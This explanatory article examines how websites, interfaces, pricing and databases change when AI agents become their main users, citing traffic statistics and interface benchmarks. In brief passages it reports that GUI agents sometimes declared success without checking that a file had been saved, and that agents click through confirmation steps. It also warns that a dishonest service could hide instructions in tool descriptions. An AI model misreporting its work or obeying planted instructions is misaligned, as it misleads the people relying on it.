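# Designing systems whose main users are AI agents

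## What does it mean for AI agents to be a system's main users?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and take actions towards a goal, without a person approving each one. Agents search shops, fill in forms, write software and make payments, often through websites, markets and rules designed for people. Designing systems mainly for agents means working out what has to change. The subject draws on computer security, economics and law, and much of it concerns how to specify and enforce limits on what an agent may do.

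### One purchase, made twice

Suppose a woman needs a new water filter for her refrigerator. She opens a shop's website, searches for the fridge's model number, looks at three of the forty results, skims a few reviews, puts a filter in the basket, enters her address and card number, and confirms the order. This takes her about ten minutes.

Six months later she gives the job to an agent. She could use Meta's Muse, which launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) describes Muse as a personal agent that runs its own browser, fills in forms and checks out. She types one sentence asking it to find the filter that fits, spend no more than $40 and get it to her by Friday. The agent runs the search, opens the product pages, picks a filter, fills in the form and pays. She is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf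 an agent acts. Meta is the operator, the person or organisation that runs an agent and can stop it. The principal and the operator are often the same, as they would be if she ran an agent on her own laptop.

In this example the agent used the shop's graphical interface (GUI), the same windows and buttons that she had used herself. The shop could also offer other interfaces. A programming interface (API) is a set of requests that one program can send to another. A request to the shop might contain a product number, a quantity and an address. On a command line (CLI), the user types commands as text, such as a line that orders item 4417. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard by which services offer AI models named tools with typed arguments, meaning each input must be of a stated kind. A shop might offer a tool called "find_product" that takes a description as text and a maximum price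 as a number. The model picks the tool and supplies the values.

Companies have started to build payment services for agents using digital signatures, blockchains, smart contracts and stablecoins. A digital signature is data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so none of them can rewrite it alone. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them only as its code allows. A stablecoin is a digital token, usually on a blockchain, whose issuer tries to keep its price equal to that of an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Cloudflare's *Bot vs. Human* page mentions a waiting list for a service that lets site owners charge in stablecoins for a web page, an API or an MCP tool.

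### What ordinary design takes for granted

According to Microsoft, a single constraint shaped the business software of the past 30 years: its users were human, so they had to be able to discover every feature and learn every workflow. Markets and laws depend on similar assumptions, which are harder to spot because hardly anyone wrote them down. Most of these assumptions are about five human traits.

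- People have limited attention. They look at a few results and stop, which is why sellers pay for a high place on the page and why regulators care where on it a warning appears.
- People act slowly. A shop can offer free searches and free cancellations because no customer will use them a thousand times an hour.
- A person has one lasting identity. Reputations, bans, credit histories and "one per customer" offers all depend on the same person still being the same person next week.
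- People share unwritten norms. No shop has to tell its customers that they shouldn't reserve the entire stock while they think it over, so contracts and terms of use can stay incomplete and still work.
- People fear penalties. Most rules are physically easy to break, and fines, dismissal and prison keep the number of breaches tolerable.

An agent lacks some of these traits more than others. The one that buys the filter can read all forty results and the returns policy without tiring, but each page uses some of its operator's computing time, so there is still a reason to limit how much it reads. An operator can start a thousand copies of an agent in the time a person takes to log in, and each copy could open its own account. AI models pick up many social norms from the human writing they learn from, but how far a designer can rely on that is an empirical question. Penalties don't deter an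 agent that has no savings or career to lose. The woman and Meta do have something to lose, so a penalty can still deter them if someone can trace the purchase back to them.

### How far agents already are the main users

The most widely quoted figure comes from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. More than 20% of the web is behind its network, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear). On 3 June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bot traffic had passed human traffic online for the first time, and attributed this to the growth of agents. The Indian Express (2026) reported the split as 57.5% bots to 42.5% people, and quoted Prince as saying that the data on the exact date were "a bit messy".

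That 57.5% is a share of requests for web pages, not of time or attention. The Indian Express pointed out that people are still well ahead in time spent on apps, streaming and endless feeds. A person who watches a two-hour film may request only one page. By contrast, in IBM's *The web's top user?*, the engineer Sandi Besen describes a research agent that runs about 20 searches to answer one person's question.

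The share also depends heavily on which requests one counts. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) used Cloudflare's data for web requests of every type and found that bots made 35.5% of them in the third quarter of 2026. The gap probably arises because a person's browser fetches dozens of images, fonts and scripts for each page, while many bots fetch only the text. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the French security company Thales puts bots at 53% in 2026 and says they overtook people in 2023. It also quotes an analyst's explanation that no single provider can see the whole web.

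A bigger problem is that the word "bots" covers much more than agents. Cloudflare uses it for any non-human traffic, including search engines' crawlers (programs that copy pages in bulk), price scrapers, monitoring tools and attackers. TechnologyChecker put all AI-related bots, including crawlers, at about a third of bot traffic in June 2026, and agents can make up only part of that.

The phrase "for the first time" also fits poorly with the company's earlier numbers. Cloudflare's review of 2025 reported that non-AI bots made half of all page requests at the start of that year, seven percentage points more than people (Cloudflare, 2025). That puts people's share at about 43%, nearly the same as in June 2026, though it had risen to 47% by early December 2025. AI bots, with Google's crawler counted separately, averaged 4.2% over the year. Cloudflare may have changed how it classifies traffic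 between the two reports, so the comparison is rough. Still, it seems that bots made most page requests well before agents made many, and that the 57.5% figure is weak evidence about agents in particular.

Better evidence comes from firms that count agents separately. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) divides AI-driven traffic into training crawlers, which collect data in bulk to build models; scrapers, which fetch fresh information for AI products such as search assistants; and agents, which navigate pages, complete forms and carry out transactions. Agent traffic grew by 7,851% in 2025, or roughly eightyfold, but HUMAN Security warns that the starting base was very low. In December 2025 agents made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, while training crawlers accounted for 67.5% over the year. These figures cover the company's own customers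 and rely partly on the names programs use to identify themselves, which anyone can fake.

Rijo reports that HUMAN counted about eight times as many agent requests in October 2026 as in August, with Muse alone responsible for 59% of the October requests. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that another security firm, DataDome, counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, but that total includes crawlers. Browsers controlled by agents, which are much closer to what "agent" means here, sent 58.2 million requests in September, less than 1% of the quarter's monthly average.

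Agents mostly browse when they visit a site. In HUMAN's October data, 85% of their requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout. Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* adds that a request for a checkout page doesn't show that anyone placed an order. The security company Cequence counted whole visits instead. Among agents it had tracked since May, 13% of visits in November included an action such as signing in, booking or paying, up from 1.4% in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*. During early holiday sales, 3% of agent visits ended in a purchase, compared with 0.2% normally. These figures are compatible with HUMAN's because a visit that ends in a purchase may include thirty page loads and a single checkout. Cequence, DataDome and HUMAN all sell tools for managing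 bots, so they benefit commercially if the subject seems urgent.

Agents are not yet the main users of the web as a whole, but they do seem to be the main users of some systems, chiefly tools for software developers. According to Osmonbekov, the payments company Stripe reported that agents issue 70% of the commands that reach its data through an API, and about a quarter of developers now design their APIs mainly for agents. Visa, Coinbase and DoorDash are among the companies that have released command-line tools with agents in mind. But the research firm PitchBook estimates that, of the $20 trillion of work that people could plausibly hand to agents, only about 1% goes through them.

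### Earlier work on programs as participants

The idea of building a system around programs that act for themselves is older than the web. In 1988 Mark S. Miller and K. Eric Drexler published several papers on what they called agoric systems, after the Greek *agora*, a marketplace. One of them, *Markets and Computation*, proposed that programs buy and sell processor time, storage and services from one another, so that prices would allocate these resources instead of the central scheduler used in an ordinary operating system. A companion paper worked out some of the rules. Programs would bid for processor time at auction and pay rent for the memory they occupied, and the system would delete data that no program was willing to pay for.

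A market of this kind needs property rights, and Miller and Drexler found a substitute for them in a programming principle called encapsulation. Under encapsulation, a program can access another program's data only by sending that program a message and waiting for a reply. This makes stealing the data impossible, so the market does not need a court to punish it.

Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin's *Rules of Encounter* (1994) is about designing conventions for automated negotiators. If several companies each build a program to bargain for them, no company can control how the others' programs behave, but they can all agree on the rules in advance. Rosenschein and Zlotkin used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to work out which rules are worth agreeing on. Good rules should not lead to one deal when another would be better for everyone, and no company should gain by departing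 from the expected strategy. They also wanted the rules to be simple, to treat all the programs alike and to work without a central referee.

In one of Rosenschein and Zlotkin's examples, two delivery agents can exchange letters before they set out on their rounds. Under a rule that divides the letters between them, an agent can sometimes get a lighter round by hiding one of its letters during the bargaining. Rosenschein and Zlotkin showed that if a weighted lottery instead decides which agent delivers everything, an agent gains nothing by hiding letters, even if its designer is selfish.

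### Systems for agents alone, and systems shared with people

Miller and Drexler, like Rosenschein and Zlotkin, could assume that every participant was a program. Some current systems come close. People rarely use an MCP tool or an agent-oriented command line directly, and trading programs have long placed many of the orders on stock exchanges. The designer of such a system can drop the menus, set limits to suit machine speeds, require a digital signature with every request and refuse anything the written rules don't allow. People are still the principals and bear the losses when something goes wrong, but they don't have to operate the system.

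The filter shop has a harder job because it serves both people and agents. If it requires signed requests, which suit agents, it may shut out the woman, who has no secret key to sign with. Free cancellations suit people but may be open to abuse when a thousand copies of a program can use them at once. Microsoft's view is that software now has to serve both classes of user, and that people will still use the screen to review work and hand it over. The shop could keep its website for people and open an API or an MCP tool for agents, but an agent that can work a browser can still use the website, and will have reason to if the prices are better there.

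Most sites' analytics tools can't distinguish agents from human visitors, according to HUMAN data reported by Search Engine Journal, and Meta says that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity" to the sites it visits. The shop may well have designed its pages, limits and returns policy for the woman, and it may not know how often the visitor is her agent.

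## Do AI agents need different interfaces from people?

A shop that wants to sell to agents can let them use its website or build them a separate interface. Building one and keeping it up to date costs money, so the shop needs some reason to think agents will do better with it.

### The case for separate interfaces

Early agents were much worse than people at using screens. When researchers first tested them on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, the best agent completed 14.41% of the tasks and people completed 78.24%. On OSWorld, which uses desktop software, the best agent scored below 12.2% and people scored 72.4%. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) quotes both results in its review of the field.

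Websites are difficult for agents partly because each extra step is another chance to fail. An agent on a website looks at a screenshot, finds the right button, clicks it and waits for the next screenshot. Ordering a fridge filter might take 15 such steps. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete the order only about 74% of the time (0.98^15). An API could take the whole order in a single request.

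In 2024 John Yang and colleagues tried to improve an agent by changing its interface instead of its model. Their system, SWE-agent, fixes software bugs. They designed commands and feedback for the model to use when moving around a project's files, editing them and running tests, and called this an agent-computer interface. According to Zhu and Cai, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports, on the first attempt. That score is now very low, but Zhu and Cai think it is still true that a benchmark score reflects both the model and its interface.

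Later work on coding agents complicates this. In 2025 some of the same developers released mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only bash, a command line that programmers have used for decades. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers now train the leading models to use bash. So the special commands may have helped mainly because the models of 2024 were weak. If so, the advantage of a separate interface should shrink as models improve, and several experiments from 2026 offer evidence on whether it does.

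### Screens against commands

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) compared graphical and command-line interfaces on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, including an audio editor, a spreadsheet and a web browser. Every agent got the same instructions, starting files and automatic checks on the final result. The GUI agents could only look at screenshots, click, drag and type. The CLI agents could change things only through "skills", ready-made commands for each program, mostly from a collection called CLI-Anything. They were told in their prompts not to edit the output files directly, because that would have tested their coding instead of the interface.

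| Model | Passed through the screen | Passed through commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5, original skills | not tested | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.5, repaired skills | not tested | 69.3% |

The best GUI agent beat the best CLI agent by 11 points, even though the CLI agent ran on a newer model. When GUI and CLI agents used the same model, the gap was 24 to 35 points. These pairs aren't perfectly matched, because the CLI agents ran inside the coding products Codex and Claude Code, but the result is surprising if screens are what hold agents back.

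The main reason is that the commands were incomplete. The original skills could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. In one task, the agent had to add four chapter labels to an audiobook. GUI agents did this through the audio editor's menus, but CLI agents had no command that reliably created the labels. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed CLI runs and attributed 93.8% of the failures to missing or faulty skills.

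After GPT-5.5 repaired the skills, its pass rate rose to 69.3%. This is an upper bound, because the repair used the same checks that later graded the agent, whereas a developer who writes commands for the public can't know in advance what every customer will want. Even with the repaired skills, the agent scored 35.3% on web tasks, compared with 88.2% for the best GUI agent.

The GUI agents failed in more varied ways. In 61.3% of the sampled failures, the agent got the sequence of operations wrong, and in the rest it couldn't find the right control. When asked to draw a four-page diagram, GUI agents reached their step limit with most of the pages unfinished, whereas a CLI agent could create and name each page directly. Step-by-step instructions raised the pass rate on 176 tasks only from 59.7% to 60.2%, although they cut the average time by a fifth. The agents seem to have failed mostly at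 carrying out procedures rather than at knowing what they were.

In some comparisons, agents that use a graphical interface (GUI) score far lower than agents that write code. In *Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization*, Vonderhorst, Ai and colleagues gave eight agents 15 tasks in a program for displaying scientific data. Codex, which writes and runs code, scored 69 out of 100. UFO, a GUI agent using the same model, scored 16. But the two also differ in how they plan and what they can do, and the study was not designed to isolate the effect of the interface. When the researchers split each task into five steps and started every step from a correct state, the GUI agents completed 60% to 65% of the steps. If success on each step is independent of the others, an agent with that success rate would complete all five about one time in ten.

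Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, controlled the comparison more tightly. They wrote software for four tasks, such as finding a place in a 3D building and picking out objects in a video, and gave it both a GUI and a text API with the same underlying operations. Recent Gemini Flash models scored 1.3 and 1.4 points higher with the GUI on two tasks and 1.2 and 4.0 points lower on the other two. The tasks were visual and used tidy screens built for the study, so an agent might do worse on a shop's website with pop-ups and several kinds of menu.

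As further support, Aggarwal and Welleck cite ApprenticeBench, a study by NeoCognition (2026), a company that develops agents meant to learn on the job. In that study, the strongest agents did at least as well through GUIs as through APIs. Aggarwal and Welleck also cite their own earlier finding that the gap between GUI-only agents and agents with API help narrowed over successive generations of Claude.

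### The same actions through MCP and a command line

A shop that builds a separate interface still has to choose its form. Comparisons of MCP with command lines are usually flawed in the same way as comparisons with screens, because one side can do more than the other.

Shi, Pang and Li removed that difference in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026). For each test environment, they wrote a single list of operations, with each argument's type and currently allowed values. A program turned this list into an MCP version and a CLI version. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent might search by filling in the "query" field of a search tool or by typing a search command followed by the same words. A decoder translated either reply into the same internal action, which the same code then checked and carried out. The two versions differed only in how they described the operations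 and in the formats of the model's reply and the feedback.

The effects were large, but neither interface was consistently better, even for a single model. Qwen3-14B, a small model with openly available weights, scored 56.7 with commands and only 20.1 with MCP in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In WebShop, it scored 59.5 with commands and 64.4 with MCP. Providers charge by the token, a word fragment that models read or write. MCP was more expensive than commands in ALFWorld, where it used about 55,000 more tokens per task, but cheaper in WebShop, where it used about 35,000 fewer.

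Shi and colleagues also compared 2,004 pairs of runs that began from the same situation, one using MCP and one using commands. In 1,889 pairs (94.3%), the runs diverged at some step, usually an early one, meaning that the agent chose a different action, failed in a different way, got a different outcome or recovered differently. Runs that diverge can still both succeed. Randomness in the model's output can also make two runs through the same interface diverge, so the interface may not be the cause in every pair.

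All six models tested were small, light or fairly old. DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored highest in nearly every setting, and its scores on the two interfaces never differed by more than four points. Gemini-2.5-Flash's scores still differed by more than ten points in ALFWorld, so the trend toward smaller gaps in stronger models isn't perfectly consistent.

Hou, Dumitru and colleagues at Scale Labs, the research arm of the AI company Scale, tested stronger models in *MCP vs. CLI* (2026). They built 50 long tasks in two simulated businesses. Most tasks needed 50 to 100 tool calls. They generated every command automatically from the corresponding MCP tool. In the business with over 30,000 records, Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 17.7% with commands and 8.5% with MCP. In the smaller business, MCP did better, at 11.8% against 7.3%. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 performed similarly with either interface.

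Their explanation is that commands mainly compensate for clumsy tool use. When GPT-5.4 ran without its reasoning mode, switching from MCP to commands cut its error rate in constructing queries from 36% to 23%. Keeping MCP and turning on reasoning instead cut it to 16%. The remaining failures had more to do with planning and with missing relevant records, which a different interface is unlikely to fix. These results fit the suspicion that SWE-agent's commands helped so much because its model needed the help.

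### What a task costs

Even when two interfaces have equal success rates, one may cost much less to use. The usual argument against MCP is that a model keeps nothing between requests, so the program running it has to resend every tool description each time. GitHub's MCP server offers 44 tools, so an agent that needs 20 exchanges to finish a job is sent all 44 descriptions 20 times. An agent with a command line needs only a short note that the GitHub program exists, because the model learned how to use it in training. Published estimates put the cost of using MCP at about 3 to 35 times that of using the command line.

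In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of using MCP and commands for one job on GitHub, which was to find an issue, change a file and propose the change to the project. They tested five models and seven scaffoldings, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools. Across 13 matched pairs, MCP cost from 0.43 to 29 times as much as commands. The choice of scaffolding had a larger and more consistent effect. Two deliberately minimal scaffoldings with no MCP support were 5 to 28 times cheaper than the other five, even when all seven used only commands. These figures count repeated text at full price, but providers usually discount it, so actual bills would probably differ less.

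Mak and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, have better data on the cost of ordinary office work. They ran 174 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, and 480 from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law. The table shows their estimates beside those of Hou and colleagues.

| Tasks | Model | Typed tools, cost per attempt | Command line, cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
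| Mak and colleagues, TheAgentCompany | Opus 4.8 | $1.20 | $0.37 |
| Mak and colleagues, TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.5 | $0.66 | $0.56 |
| Mak and colleagues, APEX-Agents | Opus 4.8 | $0.73 | $0.48 |
| Mak and colleagues, APEX-Agents | GPT-5.5 | $0.52 | $0.40 |
| Hou and colleagues | Opus 4.8 | $2.84 | $3.52 |
| Hou and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | $3.51 | $2.11 |

In the tests by Mak and colleagues, agents using the command line (bash) cost less every time than agents using typed tools. They also scored higher, with 69.4% against 44.9% for Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany. Dividing cost by the share of tasks the agent solved completely gives about $0.73 per solved task with bash and $5.00 with typed tools. But the two kinds of agent did not have the same capabilities. A bash agent can write a short program that goes through a hundred files, while the typed-tool agent had only the 60 tools the researchers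 had written for it. The saving may therefore come more from the freedom to write code than from the form of the interface.

Hou and colleagues did match capabilities, and they found that the interface that cost less with one model cost more with the other. They attribute this to the scaffolding. Opus ran in Claude Code, which saves long MCP results to files, while GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Agents SDK, which sent those results to the model again with every later request. Their costs per run and per solved task imply success rates of only 14% to 17% across the four combinations of model and interface, so a solved task cost between $12.80 and $25.20.

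In the desktop tests, all three models that used both commands and the screen were faster with commands. GPT-5.4 took 254 seconds per task with commands and 456 with the screen, though it failed more often with commands. Commands were 20% to 40% slower than MCP, partly because agents spent extra turns looking up how the commands worked.

Adding tools alongside a website doesn't guarantee that agents will use fewer tokens either. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that giving tools to web agents generally increased their token use on WebArena, most of all for an agent with a very large tool library. Agents may also ignore the tools and keep clicking through the website. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a reasoning model that could use both the screen and MCP tools called a tool on fewer than one in five tasks.

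### Designing tools and errors for agents

The details of an interface seem to matter more than whether it uses MCP or a command line, and error messages are a good place to start. Suppose that the woman's agent has found a $32 filter and tries to order it for delivery by Friday, 11 December. The shop can't deliver by then with standard post, and returns this:

```
Error 422: unable to process order.
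```

The agent can't tell whether the problem is the address, the card, the stock or the date. It might resend the same request, try a different filter or drop the deadline. It also doesn't know whether the shop has charged the card. A better version would be:

```
Problem:         standard delivery cannot arrive by 2026-12-11
Order placed:    no
Card charged:    no
Field to change: delivery_method
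Options:         standard, arrives 2026-12-14, total $32
                 express, arrives 2026-12-11, total $38
```

The agent can now see that express delivery meets both the deadline and the $40 limit. If express cost $12 extra, neither option would meet both, and the agent would have a clear reason to check with the woman. A human customer could have worked most of this out from the page around the error, or phoned the shop.

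There is some evidence that recovery from errors depends on the interface. In WebShop, the small model Qwen3-4B had a retry accepted after 77% of failed MCP calls and 50% of failed commands. Shi and colleagues also tested a program that stepped in when the model chose a valid action but expressed it wrongly. The program kept the choice fixed and had the model rewrite only the expression. This raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's score by 0.8 to 9.0 points in all six combinations of environment and interface. So an error message should make clear whether the agent asked for something impossible or just used the wrong format.

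Errors also need to reach a person. Alier Forment and colleagues misconfigured a password, so GitHub rejected every call their agent made through MCP. The agent kept working and reported partial completion, and its bill looked ordinary. Only its closing message mentioned the cause. If they had missed that message, they would have reported that over 40% of the money spent on MCP runs was wasted. The corrected figure was 12.9%, compared with 2.2% for runs that used commands.

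A successful request also needs a useful reply. After a person changes something on a screen, the screen usually shows the result, including any values the program filled in. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, CLI agents often got such default names and values wrong because nothing displayed them, while GUI agents sometimes declared success without checking that the file had been saved. The shop's reply to an order should therefore contain not just "OK" but the order's full state: its number, item, quantity, total, address and delivery date.

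If the connection drops just after an agent sends an order, the agent can't know whether the order went through, and sending it again could buy the item twice. The standard remedy is to attach a unique code to each order. The shop stores the code with the result, and if the same code arrives again, it returns the original order instead of making a new one. Programmers call such a request idempotent. On the TheAgentCompany benchmark, 16.2% of the calls by agents with only typed tools exactly repeated an earlier call. Many of these repeats may have been harmless, such as reading a file twice, but repeating a payment could charge the customer twice.

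Short outputs save money because an earlier result is often sent, and billed, again with each later request. Instead of returning forty full product pages, a search tool could return ten filters with their prices and the fridges they fit, and let the agent ask for more. Mak and colleagues tested a related idea: the model writes a small program that calls several typed tools and returns only the results it needs. This cut Opus 4.8's average token use on TheAgentCompany from 945,000 per task to 406,000. A shortened list should include the number of items left out, or the agent may conclude that the cheapest filter on the list is the cheapest in the shop.

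Tool descriptions deserve as much care as code, because a model reads every description it receives, in the same text as its instructions, whereas a person may never open the manual. If the description of an ordering tool wrongly states that prices include delivery, the agent will overspend even if it makes no mistakes itself. Some of the CLI failures in the desktop tests happened because a skill didn't behave as its documentation described. Shi and colleagues cite earlier findings that the names, descriptions and order of tools affect which ones a model picks. This gives sellers an incentive to write descriptions as advertisements. A dishonest service could also hide instructions in them, which is one reason to check permissions on each tool call outside the model.

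### What people lose when the screen goes

When the woman bought the first filter herself, the shop showed her the basket and then a summary before she confirmed. These pages slowed her down, but they gave her two chances to notice a mistake, such as ordering ten filters or typing an old address. If her agent orders through a single API call, both chances disappear.

Having agents use the same pages as people doesn't restore the checks those pages provide, because an agent treats a confirmation box as one more button to click on the way to its goal. Zhou and colleagues list missed confirmations among the reasons GUI agents failed, and their step-by-step instructions spelled out the confirmations so that agents would get past them. There seems to be little direct evidence on how many mistakes a confirmation step catches when an agent is clicking, so the discussion below mostly reasons from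 what these steps do for people.

Interfaces for people show the consequences of an action before it happens. An online shop can do the same for agents by splitting an order into two requests. The first returns the total, the delivery date and a code that expires after ten minutes, and the second uses the code to place the order. The agent can compare the offer with its instructions, and the shop has a record of what the agent saw. But an agent that misunderstood the customer will still confirm the wrong order.

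Catching that kind of mistake requires asking the woman. Zhu and Cai describe approval gates, where the software around the model stops and waits for a person. If it stops for every $5 purchase, she loses much of the benefit of having an agent, and she'll probably start approving without reading. Zhu and Cai also warn that having a takeover button doesn't prove that someone is in control. It seems better to ask rarely, about actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

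A delay can also help catch some mistakes. The shop could message the woman and hold the order for an hour before packing it, during which she could cancel for free. This gives her time to notice a mistake without having to approve anything. A delay works for a filter order, but a payment that becomes final within seconds has to be checked beforehand.

### How much rests on success, cost and checkability

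Success rates alone give most shops with a decent website little reason to build a separate interface for agents. In tests where both interfaces offered the same capabilities, the strongest models did about equally well with either. The choice of interface made a large difference mainly for weaker models, and agents did much worse with an incomplete set of commands than with the screen. Some operators will keep using small models because they are cheap, so the effects on weaker models still matter to a shop that wants those operators' business. None of these tests tried a state-of-the-art model on a large sample of live websites, so agents may struggle more with real pages than the results suggest.

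Cost is a better reason for giving agents a different interface, but it applies less widely than its advocates claim. Short outputs and economical scaffolding can save more than switching from MCP to commands, and the shop controls only the outputs.

I think the strongest reason to give agents a different interface is that it makes their requests easier to check. A typed request names an operation and its arguments. Zhu and Cai point out that this lets the service identify the caller, validate the values and record what happened. The service can enforce a $40 spending limit, for example, by checking one field. A click at a point on a screen can't be interpreted without knowing what page was showing at the time.

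The same argument counts against bash, which did best on success and cost in the office tests, because a bash command can do almost anything and is therefore hard to check in advance. Mak and colleagues recommend bash where an operator can isolate the agent from everything it might damage, and programs limited to approved tools where security rules require a fixed list. On TheAgentCompany, that restriction lowered Opus 4.8's score from 69.4% to 52.9% and raised its cost per task from $0.37 to $0.64. Part of the loss may be due to gaps in the list of tools, which better design could fill. The restriction may be worthwhile for an agent spending someone else's money, but it probably isn't for one sorting files in an isolated folder.

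## What changes when machines make most of the requests?

The experiments on interfaces followed one agent at a time. A service also has to handle the combined activity of all its visitors. Human slowness used to limit that activity without anyone planning for it.

### How slowness kept use in check

A person who compares fridge filters online for ten minutes loads perhaps a dozen pages, so the shop can run on modest servers and treat anyone who loads a hundred pages a minute as an attacker. Some common pricing models also depend on users being this slow.

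Software companies often charge per seat, meaning a fixed monthly fee for each person who uses the product. One person can only do so much in a month, so the number of seats is a fair guide to use. In *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, Lohe, Ridgely and Papper point out that a single agent can do a whole team's work around the clock. Suppose a firm pays $30 a month for each of 50 employees and then moves all their work to one agent's account. The vendor's monthly income from that firm falls from $1,500 to $30, while the load on its servers stays the same or grows. The vendor could charge by use instead, but Lohe and colleagues say many businesses avoided this because it meant building their own accounting systems and because charging per seat was often more profitable. All three write for Cloudflare, which sells a tool for charging by use, so they have a commercial reason to think per-seat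 pricing won't last.

Agents don't look at adverts, so a publisher pays to serve them a page but has no viewer to sell to advertisers. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic fell by as much as 40% in under a year in some of the categories that crawlers visit most. Much of that fall probably comes from people reading AI summaries rather than from agents browsing for them, but the publisher loses the viewer either way. AI companies and publishers have signed more than 50 licensing agreements since 2023, but Weiss and colleagues doubt that these will fully replace the lost income.

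### Five sites or 5,000

In an example from Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, a person might open about five sites before buying something, while an agent might open 5,000. The table shows what this would mean for 1,000 shoppers who each buy one item during the same five-hour evening, if a seller earns $10 on each sale.

| | 1,000 people | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |
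| Visits per second, across all sites | 0.3 | 278 |
| Purchases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average earnings per visit | $2.00 | $0.002 |

The sellers make the same number of sales but serve a thousand times as many visits. The 5,000 sites per purchase is an illustration and may be far too high for most purchases, since IBM's research agent ran only about 20 searches per question. But even 20 sites per purchase would quadruple the load.

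The usual defence is a rate limit, which caps how many requests one account can make in a given time. Rate limits work against a single heavy user, but they wouldn't help much here because the load comes from many moderate users. If all the agents open the same 5,000 sites, each site gets 1,000 visits but only one from each agent, which any limit loose enough for human customers would allow. An operator that does hit a limit can also spread its requests over more accounts.

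A shop can serve many of these visits with little computing work by sending stored copies of its product pages. Searches, stock checks and delivery quotes take more work because each may need a new database query.

### How agents query a database

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents are likely to become the main users of databases. An agent usually doesn't know how a company has arranged its data, but it can make up for this by tirelessly sending exploratory queries to find the best course of action, which the paper calls agentic speculation. An agent that wants to know why a shop's coffee sales fell might first look for the sales table, then check how it records dates, then test several explanations.

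"Supporting Our AI Overlords" attributes four traits to agentic speculation, the querying agents do as they explore data and work toward a solution. It is large in scale, because agents can send a great many queries, one after another or all at once. It is heterogeneous, because it mixes rough exploration with precise attempts at an answer. It is redundant, because many of the queries repeat the same work. It is also steerable, because useful information from the database can lead an agent to a solution in fewer queries.

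Liu and colleagues tested whether extra queries help on BIRD, a set of English questions that a model must turn into SQL, the standard language for database queries. They ran two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In one set-up, several agents tried each question independently and another agent picked an answer. In the other, a single agent kept sending queries until it settled on an answer. More attempts raised the success rate by 14% to 70%, so operators have a good reason to let their agents send extra queries.

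GPT-4o-mini then attempted each question 50 times, writing queries made up of steps such as reading a table or joining two tables. The distinct steps often came to less than 10% to 20% of the total, so an ordinary database would often run each distinct step at least five times on average.

The second study used 22 harder tasks, each with data split between two databases. OpenAI's o3 attempted every task twice and got about half of the attempts right. The researchers labelled each query by its purpose, then repeated the experiment with hints from human experts, such as which column held the relevant information.

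| Purpose of query | Average per attempt, no hints | With hints | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring tables | 3.44 | 2.95 | −14.2% |
| Exploring particular columns | 3.56 | 2.57 | −27.7% |
| Attempting part of the answer | 4.28 | 2.71 | −36.6% |
| Attempting the whole answer | 1.26 | 1.05 | −16.6% |
| All queries | 12.67 | 10.38 | −18.1% |

A saving of 18% is useful but modest, and a database that had to produce its own hints might do worse than the experts. The numbers also only weakly support the claim about scale. Liu and colleagues write that an agent could in theory send hundreds or thousands of requests a second, but o3 needed about 13 queries per attempt. A database would have to serve many agents, or agents that try each task many times, before the volume of requests became overwhelming.

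Newer models may also behave differently. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 typically answers a question with one large Python program that inspects the tables, queries the database and combines the results. Such a program can still send many queries, but the model doesn't reason between them, so a hint that arrives halfway through is less likely to change what it does.

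The strongest evidence that agents use systems differently from people concerns changes to data. Some databases let users create a branch, a copy where they can try changes without affecting the original. At Neon, a database company, Liu and colleagues observed that agents created 20 times as many branches as people and undid their changes 50 times as often. For example, an agent looking for a new crew for a delayed flight might try dozens of rosters and discard all but one.

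### A database built for agents

Liu and colleagues propose that an agent send a "probe", which contains one or more queries and a "brief" in ordinary language. The brief explains the agent's goal and progress, how accurate the answer must be and which queries matter most. An agent that wants a rough comparison of sales on the US west and east coasts could ask for figures from any two states on each coast, and the database would pick the states that needed the least computation. The agent could also include a rule for stopping early, for example when new results look much like the old ones.

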